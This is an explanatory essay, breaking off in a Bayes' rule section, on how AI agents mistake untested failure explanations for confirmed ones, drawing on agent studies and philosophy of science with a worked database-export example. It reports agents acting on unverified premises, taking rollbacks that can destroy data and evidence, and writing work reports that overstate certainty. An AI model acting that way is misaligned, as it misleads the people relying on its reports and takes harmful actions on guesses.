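# Teaching AI agents to keep untested explanations separate from confirmed ones

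## How an agent comes to believe it knows why something failed

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons in writing, uses a tool and reads the result. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, operations teams use them to look after running services, and scientists use them to run experiments. When something fails in any of these jobs, the agent has to find the original fault that caused it. Engineers call this root cause analysis.

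Agents explain failures quickly, often too quickly. A program crashes, the agent writes down a cause that would account for the crash, and its next action already assumes that the cause is right. An explanation, or hypothesis, is a statement of what caused a failure or an odd result. It is sometimes right, but it reads the same whether or not anybody has checked it, both to the person who receives the agent's report and to the agent when it works from its own earlier notes.

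### What the agent reads at step 4

In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison proposed defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he thought the field could agree on. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model alone takes text in, puts text out and stops, with no memory between calls. The scaffold is the program around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and loop. Some people call this program the harness, and some use the two words for different parts of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms, which is simpler. A step is one pass through the loop. A trace (or transcript, or trajectory) is the full record of a run, with the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results.

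*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model produces reasoning and a request to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the reasoning, the command and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends it all back to the model. OpenAI keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one so that the server can reuse earlier computation.

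So the model's input at step 4 includes what it wrote at step 3. Codex labels each item by type, which separates command output from reasoning, but it doesn't label individual claims within an item. The same stretch of reasoning can contain "the deploy finished at 01:40", which the agent read in a log, and "the deploy caused this", which it assumed without evidence, both written as flat statements in the past tense.

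*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent came to treat a guess as fact. The agent, a 2025 Gemini model, had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. Its first command used sudo, the Unix program that runs a command with administrator rights, and the shell returned "sudo: not found". That error means only that the program is missing, but the agent wrote "It seems I don't have sudo privileges". It then tried a single line that would create the directory without sudo and then use sudo to add a group, and got the same error. One step later it dropped the "seems" and wrote "I lack permissions to create /srv/shared", then built the directory somewhere else. The second error was evidence against the guess. The shell would have reached the sudo step only if the first step had succeeded, so /srv/shared almost certainly existed by then. Zhao and colleagues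 class the mistake as a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment.

In longer runs, an agent can also lose track of the difference between what a command returned and what the model guessed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text per call (its context window), so when a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of items with a shorter one. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that became the new input, with no separate fields for command results and guesses.

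Models also can't be relied on to remember which text they generated and which they were given. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models word pairs, some complete and some with a second word for the model to supply, and then asked where each second word had come from. When asked immediately, the models recognised all of their own words. After a delay, and without feedback, they correctly attributed 38% of their own words and 76% of the words they had been given. Word pairs are very different from a debugging session and these models are old, so I would not apply the figures to current agents. Still, the models tended to err towards treating their own words as given, which is the unhelpful direction for an agent that needs to keep its guesses separate from what it has confirmed.

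The wording of a note affects what an agent does with it later. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false note about a user's access rights and varied only the phrasing. When the note said Alice was an admin, all five granted every request that an admin could make. When it said she was "probably" an admin, two models granted nothing and the other three granted far fewer requests. Memory products tend to leave out such qualifiers. In a test with no attacker, Kwon gave two of them, mem0 and LangMem, sessions that included an early remark that Alice was an admin. She later lost that status in a session the agent never saw. Both products stored her admin status as plain fact, and the agent then wrongly granted 69% and 75% of sixteen requests. One independent author constructed these cases, and the pattern across models deserves more weight than the rates.

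A follow-up paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), compares English with languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone. English makes this optional, and a summariser drops optional words first. Doubt written as a labelled field survived severe compression more often than the same doubt in brackets (30% against 14% on one model, 56% against 41% on another), though on the first model the labelled form was still usually lost.

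### A failed export

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that exports data from its database, which an outside provider hosts. A deploy, the release of a new version of the company's software, finishes at 01:40. At 02:00 the export fails with "connection timed out". An agent on duty reads the log and the deploy history. Three causes fit:

- **A:** the deploy shortened a timeout, so the job now gives up before the database answers.
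- **B:** the database ran out of connections, and the job waited in vain for a free one.
- **C:** the provider's network faltered for a few minutes.

The agent writes "the deploy caused this" and rolls the deploy back. It got from the error message to the deploy by abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a puzzling fact to an explanation that would account for it. No diagnosis can start without that step, but the agent went wrong when it rolled back the deploy as if the explanation were settled. Any statement the agent makes about the failure has one of four statuses.

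| Status | What stands behind the sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A tool's output contains it | "The job failed at 02:00 with 'connection timed out'." |
| Inferred | It fits what the agent has seen, but has faced no check that could have shown it false | "The deploy caused this." |
| Tested | It has passed such a check, but its rivals might have passed too | "The deploy caused this: the job ran after I rolled it back." |
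| Confirmed | It has passed a check that its main rivals would probably have failed | "The shorter timeout caused this: with connections free and the network normal, the job fails on the new setting and runs on the old one." |

An untested explanation is a claim about causes that nobody has checked. Careful people go wrong when they treat one passed check as confirmation. Suppose a job fails, someone rolls back a recent change, and the job then runs. The rerun was a real check on whether the change caused the failure, because a second failure would have counted against that explanation. But the job would also have run if a restart during the rollback had freed the connections, or if the network had recovered by itself, so the rerun doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

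A discriminating test is an observation or intervention whose likely result depends on which of the rival explanations is true. Here the agent could leave the new version in place, wait until the database has free connections and the provider's network responds normally, and run the job again. The job should succeed if B or C is right and fail again if A is right. If it fails, and then succeeds once the agent restores the old timeout and changes nothing else, A is confirmed. Somebody may still overturn A later, for example by finding that the old timeout had been hiding a steadily slowing query for weeks.

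Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. An app played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component, a destination stream, might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". A replacement then built without errors, but this did not test whether the original component had caused the problem. Bypassing the wider audio-processing chain later succeeded, but it removed several possible causes at once, so it could not show whether the reported one was responsible.

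An agent can also mistake an inference for an observation. In another of the runs that Zhao and colleagues print, a command to enter a repository failed without returning any output. The agent had observed only the empty output, but it inferred that it was inside the repository and built a whole website in the wrong directory. Untested explanations can also come from the bug report. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, includes a ticket whose human reporter blamed the speed control. All three hypotheses from the baseline system adopted that theory, although the system could query the telemetry. A separate analyst agent, which got the reporter's observations without the theory, could identify the correct cause. A reporter's theory can still be useful, though. In another ticket, it led to a hypothesis that experts rated highly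 and no other model-based analyst produced.

Some tools already sort an agent's claims in a related way. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) separates what a tool returned from what the agent inferred, found absent, took on another source's word or based on no tool evidence. That scheme records where a claim came from, while the four statuses also record what tests it has passed. A claim's status depends on its premises too. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an intermediate claim counts for no more than its weakest premise. If "the deploy caused this" is only inferred, so is "the rollback will fix tomorrow's export", even if the second follows from the first.

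Premature commitment means acting on or reporting one explanation while the evidence still allows others that matter to the decision. An agent doesn't need to distinguish between explanations that call for the same action. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) use the term for settling early in a way that prevents useful revision, and they warn that settling doesn't itself show whether an answer is right. Across repeated runs, their main model's internal states looked about as similar on questions it consistently got wrong as on questions it got right.

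A good result can hide the agent's failure to test its explanation. If the cause was C, the export runs the next night and the agent appears to have fixed it. An outcome measure, which scores only the final answer or fix, would give the agent full marks, while a process measure, which scores how the agent got there, would show that the agent ran no check that distinguished A from C.

### Hallucination, miscalibration and lying

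*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces by guessing when it is uncertain. The export agent is guessing too, so the two faults are related. But the deploy, the error and the twenty minutes between them are all real. The agent's only unsupported claim is that the deploy caused the error, and that may be true. Hallucinations are incorrect by definition, while an explanation can be correct even though nobody has tested it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in large online services, likewise puts locking onto an early clue and fabricating a cause under separate headings.

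Miscalibration is a mismatch between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. A well-calibrated agent can still act on an untested explanation. It could put the chance that a deploy caused the failure at 70%, be right in 70% of such cases, and roll back the deploy without checking. Better calibration would certainly help, since an accurate 70% estimate gives a reason to check, but the wording of current models is a poor guide to which explanations are guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested question answering, found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but the difference is too small to separate right answers from wrong ones by whether they are hedged.

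*Did you lie?* (2026) defines a lie as a statement that the assistant believes is false when it makes it, and explicitly excludes sincere error. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) takes a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. By that standard the export agent is probably sincere, since it would blame the deploy no matter who asked. It would be different if the agent reported "I verified that the deploy was the cause" without running a check, because that would be a false statement about its own actions. Yang and colleagues put misreported actions and unsupported causal explanations in separate categories, and Zhao and colleagues treat fabricated success as a separate behaviour. Sincere error and lying can be hard to tell apart. In the audio case, "might" became "doesn't" between the assessment and the report, and we can't tell from the wording alone whether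 the model lost the hedge by accident while rewriting or left it out knowing the claim was still uncertain.

### Where "confabulation" fits

People often use the word *confabulation* for giving a plausible cause without access to the real one. The term comes from neurology, where it describes patients, usually with brain damage or dementia, who confidently produce false memories without intending to deceive. Psychologists can also provoke confabulation, as *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses the term, by asking people a question they cannot answer and getting an answer anyway.

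The word "confabulation" captures how fluent and apparently sincere these explanations are. It fits an agent best when the evidence is gone, for instance when someone asks about the failed export after the logs have expired. Most of the time, though, the agent has access to the evidence and does not use it. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, identifies a recurrent failure in which the agent found related material, stopped before the code or schema that would have settled the matter, and filled the gap with a convention that sounded reasonable. Unlike a patient with amnesia, these agents could have checked by opening one more file. Their traces were not necessarily short, because an agent that stops investigating early may spend a long time polishing the result.

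*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in an almost opposite, technical sense, reserving it for wrong outputs that persist whatever one changes when running the model, whereas an agent that says "The deploy caused this" might drop that explanation after checking the connection count once.

### Why not check everything

How much an untested explanation matters depends on what the agent does next. If the agent only uses it to decide which log to open first, a wrong guess wastes a minute. A mistaken rollback does more harm, and some rollbacks can't be undone. If the deploy added a column to the database, rolling it back may delete whatever customers have entered since. A rollback can also destroy evidence, because the restart clears the connections and nobody can then count how many were in use at 02:00 unless something recorded the number. *Analytic Abduction* (2026)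 recommends requiring more evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would do far more harm than investigating further, and less when mistakes are recoverable and delay is harmful.

Every command an agent runs to check an explanation takes time and adds text to the prompt. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust its context window. Verifying every trivial assumption therefore leads to compaction, which can make the agent's notes less precise. Some checks are also risky, since rerunning an export may send customers the same file twice. Others may be impossible because the fault, such as a four-minute network failure, has already ended.

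General instructions to be careful work poorly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers prompted models to check their own work during a long mechanical task, in which earlier errors in the context led to further errors. The prompting did not fully fix the problem, and it used up tokens and context faster. Letting models reason at length before answering does remove the effect, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), so the experiment is better evidence that routine self-checks use up tokens and context than that models have a lasting weakness. When Kwon told the access-control agents to distrust their stored notes, they stopped wrongly granting requests, but they also referred every request to a human, even when the note was correct. Three of the models then got a second source, a staff directory that was accurate by construction. With that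 one lookup available, they decided every case correctly and referred none.

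## What philosophers of science say about proposing and accepting an explanation

Proposing an explanation and accepting it are different acts, and philosophers have argued for more than a century about what justifies each. The word "abduction" is now used for both. Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined it, meant only proposing an explanation, while most philosophers today mean accepting one because it is better than the alternatives. The export agent had good grounds for proposing the deploy as a cause but very weak grounds for accepting it.

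### Peirce's schema

Peirce set the inference out in lectures at Harvard in 1903. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact.
2. If a certain hypothesis were true, that fact would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is "reason to suspect" that the hypothesis is true.

Premise 1 depends on what the investigator expected. A timeout is surprising if the export has run every night for a year, and much less so if it fails every week. Premise 2 is a conditional from the hypothesis to the fact: if the timeout was shortened, a timeout error would be unsurprising. It doesn't rule out other hypotheses that would make the error just as unsurprising, which is why the conclusion is so weak. In the export case, the schema works equally well for the shorter timeout (A), the shortage of connections (B) and the network fault (C), so the agent has reason to suspect all three.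 If the schema justified belief, the agent would have to believe both that the timeout alone caused the failure and that the network alone did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* attributes to Peirce the view that abduction supplies a hypothesis and other kinds of inference test it. Deduction works out what else should be observable if the hypothesis is true, and induction reaches a verdict by checking those consequences. ("Induction" here means testing, though most people use it to mean generalising from a sample.) In the export example, abduction suggests the shorter timeout. Deduction gives the prediction that the job will fail again on the new setting even when the database has free connections, and induction consists of running the job to see whether it does. Peirce came to this division late, and in 1910 he admitted that he had more or less mixed up hypothesis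 and induction in most of what he printed before the turn of the century.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the schema can't describe how anyone gets a new idea, because the hypothesis already appears in premise 2, so the investigator must have thought of it before the inference starts. The schema might instead be a filter that decides which ideas deserve a test. Frankfurt rejected that reading too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact and the filter would let them all through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that making a fact a matter of course may take more than accounting for it, so perhaps only a handful of hypotheses pass. An article in *The Commens Encyclopedia* (2000), a reference work on Peirce, includes both generating and selecting hypotheses under abduction, but doubts that he gave a convincing argument for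 treating it as having its own standard of correctness. For someone debugging a program, the filter reading is the useful one, since it treats an explanation that passes as something to check.

### Which guess to test first

Peirce thought that even well-prepared investigators guess wrong more often than right, so which guess they test first matters a good deal. He treated this choice as a question of economics. In manuscripts from around 1901, he discussed the cost of testing a guess, the guess's value and its relation to other guesses.

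An unlikely guess may be worth testing first if the test takes almost no effort. If the guess fails, it can be ruled out, and if it unexpectedly survives, that is useful to know early. By this rule, the export agent should count the open database connections before it touches the deploy, even if it thinks the deploy is the more likely cause, because the count takes a second and changes nothing.

Peirce used the game of Twenty Questions to illustrate the relations between guesses. A good player starts with questions that split the possibilities roughly in half, and twenty such answers can single out one thing among about a million. The export agent could ask whether other programs also failed to open new connections at 02:00. A shortage of connections or a network fault should have affected them too, so if only the export failed, B and C both become less likely. Peirce also thought that a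 simple hypothesis could be worth trying even when it was probably false, if the trial would put the investigator in a good position for the next one. He called this a good "leave", a term from billiards.

Peirce's rule for choosing which guess to test first requires the investigator to judge effort and plausibility before learning much about the case, and Peirce himself warned that a subjective sense of what is likely can be treacherous. The rule also orders only the guesses that somebody has made, so a cause nobody has thought of goes untested, however easy the test would be. Peirce partly answered this by arguing that people have a natural tendency to guess right, since their guesses succeed more often than luck would allow. Later critics of abduction attacked that kind of confidence.

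### Inference to the best explanation

In 1965 the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman described an inference that ends in accepting an explanation, and called it inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook version, in which you start with some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, and infer that the one that best explains the evidence is true. Suppose two friends have a terrible row, and someone later sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they made up, so you conclude that they did. You might withdraw that conclusion if you learned that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, even though everything you knew before is still true.

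Harman asked for more than the textbook version does. In the passage that heads a chapter of the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, he says that an investigator must be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses before drawing the conclusion. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter, raises the possibility that nobody can do this in typical cases, so that the inference typically lacks the warrant Harman wanted. In *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman says that what counts as a rival is an unsolved problem, because competing hypotheses need not contradict each other. For example, the export might have failed because the timeout was shorter *and* the database was slow to free a connection, with neither enough on its own.

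Peter Lipton, the best-known defender of inference to the best explanation, distinguished two senses of "best". The *likeliest* explanation is the one the evidence most supports, and the *loveliest* is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be one without being the other. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is hard to deny but explains almost nothing. A good conspiracy theory would explain a great deal if it were true, but it is usually false. If "best" just means likeliest, the rule amounts to "believe whatever is most probable", which doesn't help people work out what is most probable. Lipton therefore defended the more interesting claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, reads Lipton's version as a modest one, on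 which the inference never warrants absolute confidence in its conclusion.

Lipton named the two obvious objections. "Hungerford's objection", after the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, is that people may disagree about which explanation is loveliest. "Voltaire's objection" is that we have no reason to think we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds. Evidence from psychology is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated its probability, and work by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated simple explanations. It also cites experiments by Jonah Schupbach and Igor Douven, who wrote the entry, in which participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate.

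"The deploy caused this" is a lovely explanation because it has one cause, a clear mechanism and a gap of only twenty minutes between the deploy and the failure. But it would have all these merits even if the network had caused the failure.

### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) Bas van Fraassen made an objection that grants investigators all the skill they like at judging which explanation is best. As an argument it runs:

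1. An investigator can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of.
2. All of those may be false, in which case the best of them is false too.
3. So to consider the best one probably true, the investigator must already believe that the truth is probably on the list.
4. Comparing the listed explanations with each other gives no reason to believe that.
5. So winning the comparison does not by itself justify belief.

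Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives an example in which someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and finds that the cheese has gone. The only explanations that come to mind are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but nobody should believe it. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen (1997), add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the bad lot objection would stand even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally true. People choose from the explanations they have come up with, so they would still need a further premise to link that general truth to their own list. Van Fraassen considered whether people might have a gift for hitting on the right explanation, as Peirce had supposed,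 but found it implausible to assume so in advance.

Some philosophers reply that the objection fails. Lipton's first idea was to compare an explanation with its own denial, since one of the two must be true. But a denial hardly explains anything. If you come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, "nobody broke in" explains neither. The break-in is then automatically the better explanation, as any explanation would be when compared with its denial.

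Lipton also argued that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants that scientists rank theories reliably. To do so they rely on background theories, which must be roughly true or the rankings would go wrong. But scientists arrived at those background theories by thinking up candidates and ranking them, so they must be fairly good at thinking up true ones. Dellsén distinguishes two meanings of "reliable" in this argument. Scientists can rank theories by how well the evidence supports them, but evidence can mislead, so their background theories may still be false. Geologists once ranked fixed continents above continental drift, and they were right to, given the evidence they had. Ranking theories by how close they are to the truth would require true background theories, but scientists can judge that closeness only through the evidence.

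Schupbach replied in 2014 that no form of inference can guarantee the quality of its inputs. Even a valid deduction can produce falsehoods from false premises. Dellsén's answer, which seems right, is that the premises in the missing cheese case are all true. There was scratching, and the prank was the best of the three explanations considered. Yet these premises led to an improbable conclusion, which can't happen in a valid deduction.

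Other philosophers accept that the rule needs changing. Alan Musgrave would require the winning explanation to be satisfactory as well as best, though nobody has said in general what makes an explanation satisfactory. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the winner is closer to the truth than the other candidates. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that justification never came from comparing rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only after the investigator has formed justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which happens relatively late in an inquiry. Dellsén himself returns part of the way to Peirce and has the investigator adopt the best explanation as a working hypothesis to organise further work. A bad lot is no objection to this, since an investigator can do no better than use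 the best available idea to guide the next test.

### The export job with its true cause missing

Suppose the real cause, D, is not among the three on the export agent's list. The deploy restarted the export program at 01:40, and the program looked up the database's network address as it started. At 01:50 the provider moved the database to a new address. At 02:00 the export tried to connect to the old address, got no response, and timed out.

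The agent compares A, B and C and picks A. Nothing it has seen counts against A. The log shows that the job gave up after exactly the new, shorter limit, which fits A, but a job that calls a dead address gives up after the same limit. The agent is wrong, though it may have ranked its three explanations perfectly.

If the agent adds "something else" to its list, as Lipton's reply suggests, the list is complete, but the new entry predicts nothing the agent could check. It is useful only as a reminder that ruling out B and C doesn't establish A. Musgrave's requirement wouldn't help either, because A explains the error, its timing and the length of the wait very well. Davey's condition might help, because an agent that followed it would find out what else had changed since the last successful run, and would add D to the list after seeing the provider's maintenance notice. On Dellsén's view, the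 agent may keep working with A, provided that this means testing it.

Rolling back the deploy would be especially misleading here because it restarts the program, which then looks up the address again, and the export runs.

### Several hypotheses at once

A century earlier, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin had proposed a practical defence in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that *Science* printed in 1890. He describes how a premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one and finally a "ruling theory". Along the way the investigator grows fond of it and, without noticing, lingers over the facts that fit and neglects the rest. Chamberlin didn't think a tentative attitude was enough protection. He wrote that people satisfy their consciences by holding a theory provisionally, but that no amount of provisional holding justifies a final conviction while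 the investigation is still partial. In the export job example, an agent that writes "the deploy probably caused this" still needs to check the connection count.

Chamberlin's rule was to consider every rational explanation and develop all the tenable ones side by side, without favouring any. Each hypothesis suggests facts to look for that the others would not, and the investigator is less likely to stop after finding one real cause. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists said that the basins were old river valleys with blocked outlets, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the earth's crust had sagged. He thought that all three were partly right, so choosing any one of them would have given the wrong answer, and the real problem was to work out how much each had contributed.

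Chamberlin also raised the main objection to his method. A mind that responds to every grain of evidence may never settle, like a chemist's balance used to weigh coal, and in practical affairs a quick decision with some error is often better than a precise one that comes late. For such affairs he recommended the method mainly for the inquiries before an enterprise, rather than for carrying it out, but an engineer repairing a broken service has to investigate and act at the same time.

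Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned Chamberlin's habit of mind into a routine. Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other sciences, and decided that the main reason was method. Their practitioners repeatedly went through the same steps:

1. Write down alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
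3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Divide whatever survives into finer hypotheses and start again.

One of Platt's examples is the question of whether the two strands of the DNA double helix stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and showed that the strands separate. Platt also describes the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sidney Brenner in Cambridge. The latest result was at the top, followed by two or three explanations or a list headed "What he did wrong", and then the experiments that could shorten the list. To keep oneself honest, Platt recommended asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis and what hypothesis a given experiment disproves.

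The method works best when someone can list the possibilities. Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard telling biologists that there were only about five ways proteins could be synthesised, so a few experiments would decide between them. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that nobody can write out a complete set of alternatives, which is the bad lot problem in a laboratory setting. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment that also counts against Platt, in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to discover or approximate the truth than people who ran simple tests of a single false hypothesis. Platt's own case would not pass his test either, because he offers no comparison that could have come out against him. He mentions rival explanations for the fast sciences, such as easier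 subject matter, better people and bigger contracts, but calls them important but inadequate and goes on to tell success stories.

### Refutation and severe tests

Platt's emphasis on exclusion draws on Karl Popper, who held that science advances only by disproof, because a later explanation may always turn out to be as good or better. Popper's rule is to state an explanation that some possible result would refute, and then to look for that result. Platt tells a story, perhaps apocryphal, of a chemistry professor who explained to his class why a chemical bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the table showed it was shorter, the professor said that was still easy to understand and gave another reason. In incident reports, "a transient infrastructure issue" often has the same flaw, because hardly any log could count against it. "The new ten-second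 limit is too short for this job" is a better hypothesis, because a single run that finishes in four seconds would cast doubt on it.

A test can refute a hypothesis even when one expects the hypothesis to pass, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in reply to Peter Wason's rule-discovery experiment. Someone looking for a refutation therefore doesn't have to choose only tests they expect the hypothesis to fail.

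The main objection to Popper concerns hypotheses that survive testing. Popper called them "corroborated" and insisted that this only described their past performance. Wesley Salmon asked how a description of past performance could justify relying on a hypothesis to make a prediction. An engineer who has to predict whether tonight's export will run needs that justification.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's demand for tests and adds a standard for how strongly passing a test supports a claim. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later books, she argues that a result supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have revealed an error if the claim were false. She calls such a test severe. In one of her examples, a traveller checks whether she has gained weight by stepping on several scales, all of which correctly register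 objects of known weight. None shows a gain. A real gain would almost certainly have shown up, so the traveller has good evidence that she hasn't gained weight.

By Mayo's standard, the successful export after the rollback was not a severe test, because it had little chance of exposing a mistake about the deploy. Her standard is stricter than the one for a "confirmed" explanation, because a claim can be false in ways that no listed rival covers. Critics say nobody can work out how a test would come out if a hypothesis were false in a way no one has imagined. Mayo's answer is to test narrow claims, each with a few definite ways of being wrong. Another critic, Colin Howson, objected that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be improbable if it was improbable enough beforehand, as with a positive result on a good test for a very rare disease. Bayes' rule accounts for this by combining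 the prior probability with the test result. Mayo replies that she is measuring how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is. That is fair, though someone choosing between actions will want to know both.

### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction rarely proves that the hypothesis behind it is false, so Popper's rule is harder to apply than it looks. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had explained why in 1906. A hypothesis hardly ever yields a prediction without background assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other parts of the theory. If the prediction fails, at least one of the hypothesis and these assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't show which one.

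When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in an assumption used with it, and astronomers have met both cases. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the assumption that there were no further planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the law and gave up the assumption, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit in 1915.

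Duhem wanted investigators to remember, before giving up a hypothesis, what else the prediction relied on. He thought that no formula could settle which part to blame, and he left the choice to the scientist's "good sense". The obvious objection is that this lets people protect a favourite theory for ever by blaming something else each time. Popper's answer was to allow a new assumption only if somebody could test it separately. The proposal that Neptune existed met that condition because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. The proposal that Vulcan existed also met it, and astronomers' failure to find the planet counted against the proposal.

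The same difficulty affects a prediction that comes true. Suppose the check for A comes out as predicted, and the job fails with the new timeout but succeeds after the agent restores the old one. Suppose also that the program reads its settings only at startup, so the agent had to restart it to restore the old timeout. The restart made the program look up the database's new address, which fixed the job. The background assumption that only the timeout had changed was false. The agent can test that assumption by putting the new timeout back, restarting the program and running the job again. If A is right, the job should fail again.

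### Scientific debugging

Programmers routinely use a version of this process, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller describes in *Why Programs Fail* (2005) as "scientific debugging". The programmer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits everything observed so far, uses it to predict something not yet observed, and runs an experiment to test the prediction. The programmer then makes the hypothesis more specific if the prediction holds, or looks for another if it doesn't. This repeats until the hypothesis can't be refined further, at which point Zeller calls it a diagnosis.

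Zeller's worked example is a small program that sorts numbers. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. He first supposes that the numbers are still correct when they reach the sorting function, so the function should receive only 11 and 14. In the debugger he sees that it receives three numbers, with an extra 0 at the end, so he rejects the hypothesis. He next supposes that the wrong count causes the failure. If so, changing the count from 3 to 2 by hand should produce the right output, and it does. The count came from the number of words on the command line, which includes the program's name. He subtracts one in the code and the program works. The explanation fitted as soon as he saw the count of 3, but he didn't accept it until he had changed that one value and watched the failure disappear.

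Zeller tells programmers to write down each round so that they don't repeat experiments or forget what they have ruled out. If D is the true cause, a log of the export failure might look like this.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C: no free connections, or a network fault | Other programs also failed to open new connections at 02:00 | Read their logs | They connected normally | Both rejected, if those programs use the same database and network route |
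| A: the shorter timeout | The job fails on the new setting and runs on the old one | Run it on each, restarting after the change | As predicted | A survives, but the restart is a second change |
| A again | The job fails once the new setting is back | Restore the new setting, restart, run | The job succeeds | A rejected |
| D: the program kept an old address | The job fails at the old address and runs at the new one, with the same settings | Set each address by hand | As predicted | D confirmed, given that the provider moved the database after the program started |

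The third row requires one more run, but without that run the log would have ended with the wrong cause marked as confirmed. The fourth requires someone to have read the provider's maintenance notice. In Zeller's cycle, programmers test a hypothesis and look for another if it fails, but the cycle can't guarantee that they will think of the right one. The automated versions, in which a language model proposes the hypotheses and a program runs the experiments, have the same limitation.

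The full procedure is also slow, and most bugs don't need it. Zeller advises trying the quick and dirty way first, for up to ten minutes or so, and opening the log when the time runs out.

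## When a test is worth its cost: the arithmetic

Zeller's ten-minute limit is a rule of thumb for how much checking a bug deserves. Decision theory gives a more exact answer, given estimates of how likely each explanation is, how likely each test result would be under each explanation, and what tests and mistakes cost. The method is general, though the numbers for the export job below are invented.

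### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. When two explanations compete, the rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as how much better one explanation predicts the data than the other. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which reports on the CIA's trials of the theorem, calls evidence "diagnostic" when it is more likely under one explanation than the other. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is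 imminent as when it isn't, news of such a move doubles the odds that war is imminent.

Say the export agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to A (the deploy shortened a timeout), 0.3 to B (the database ran out of connections) and 0.2 to C (a network fault), and assumes that exactly one of them is true. Ranking A first is reasonable because Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, recommends recent changes as a productive place to start.

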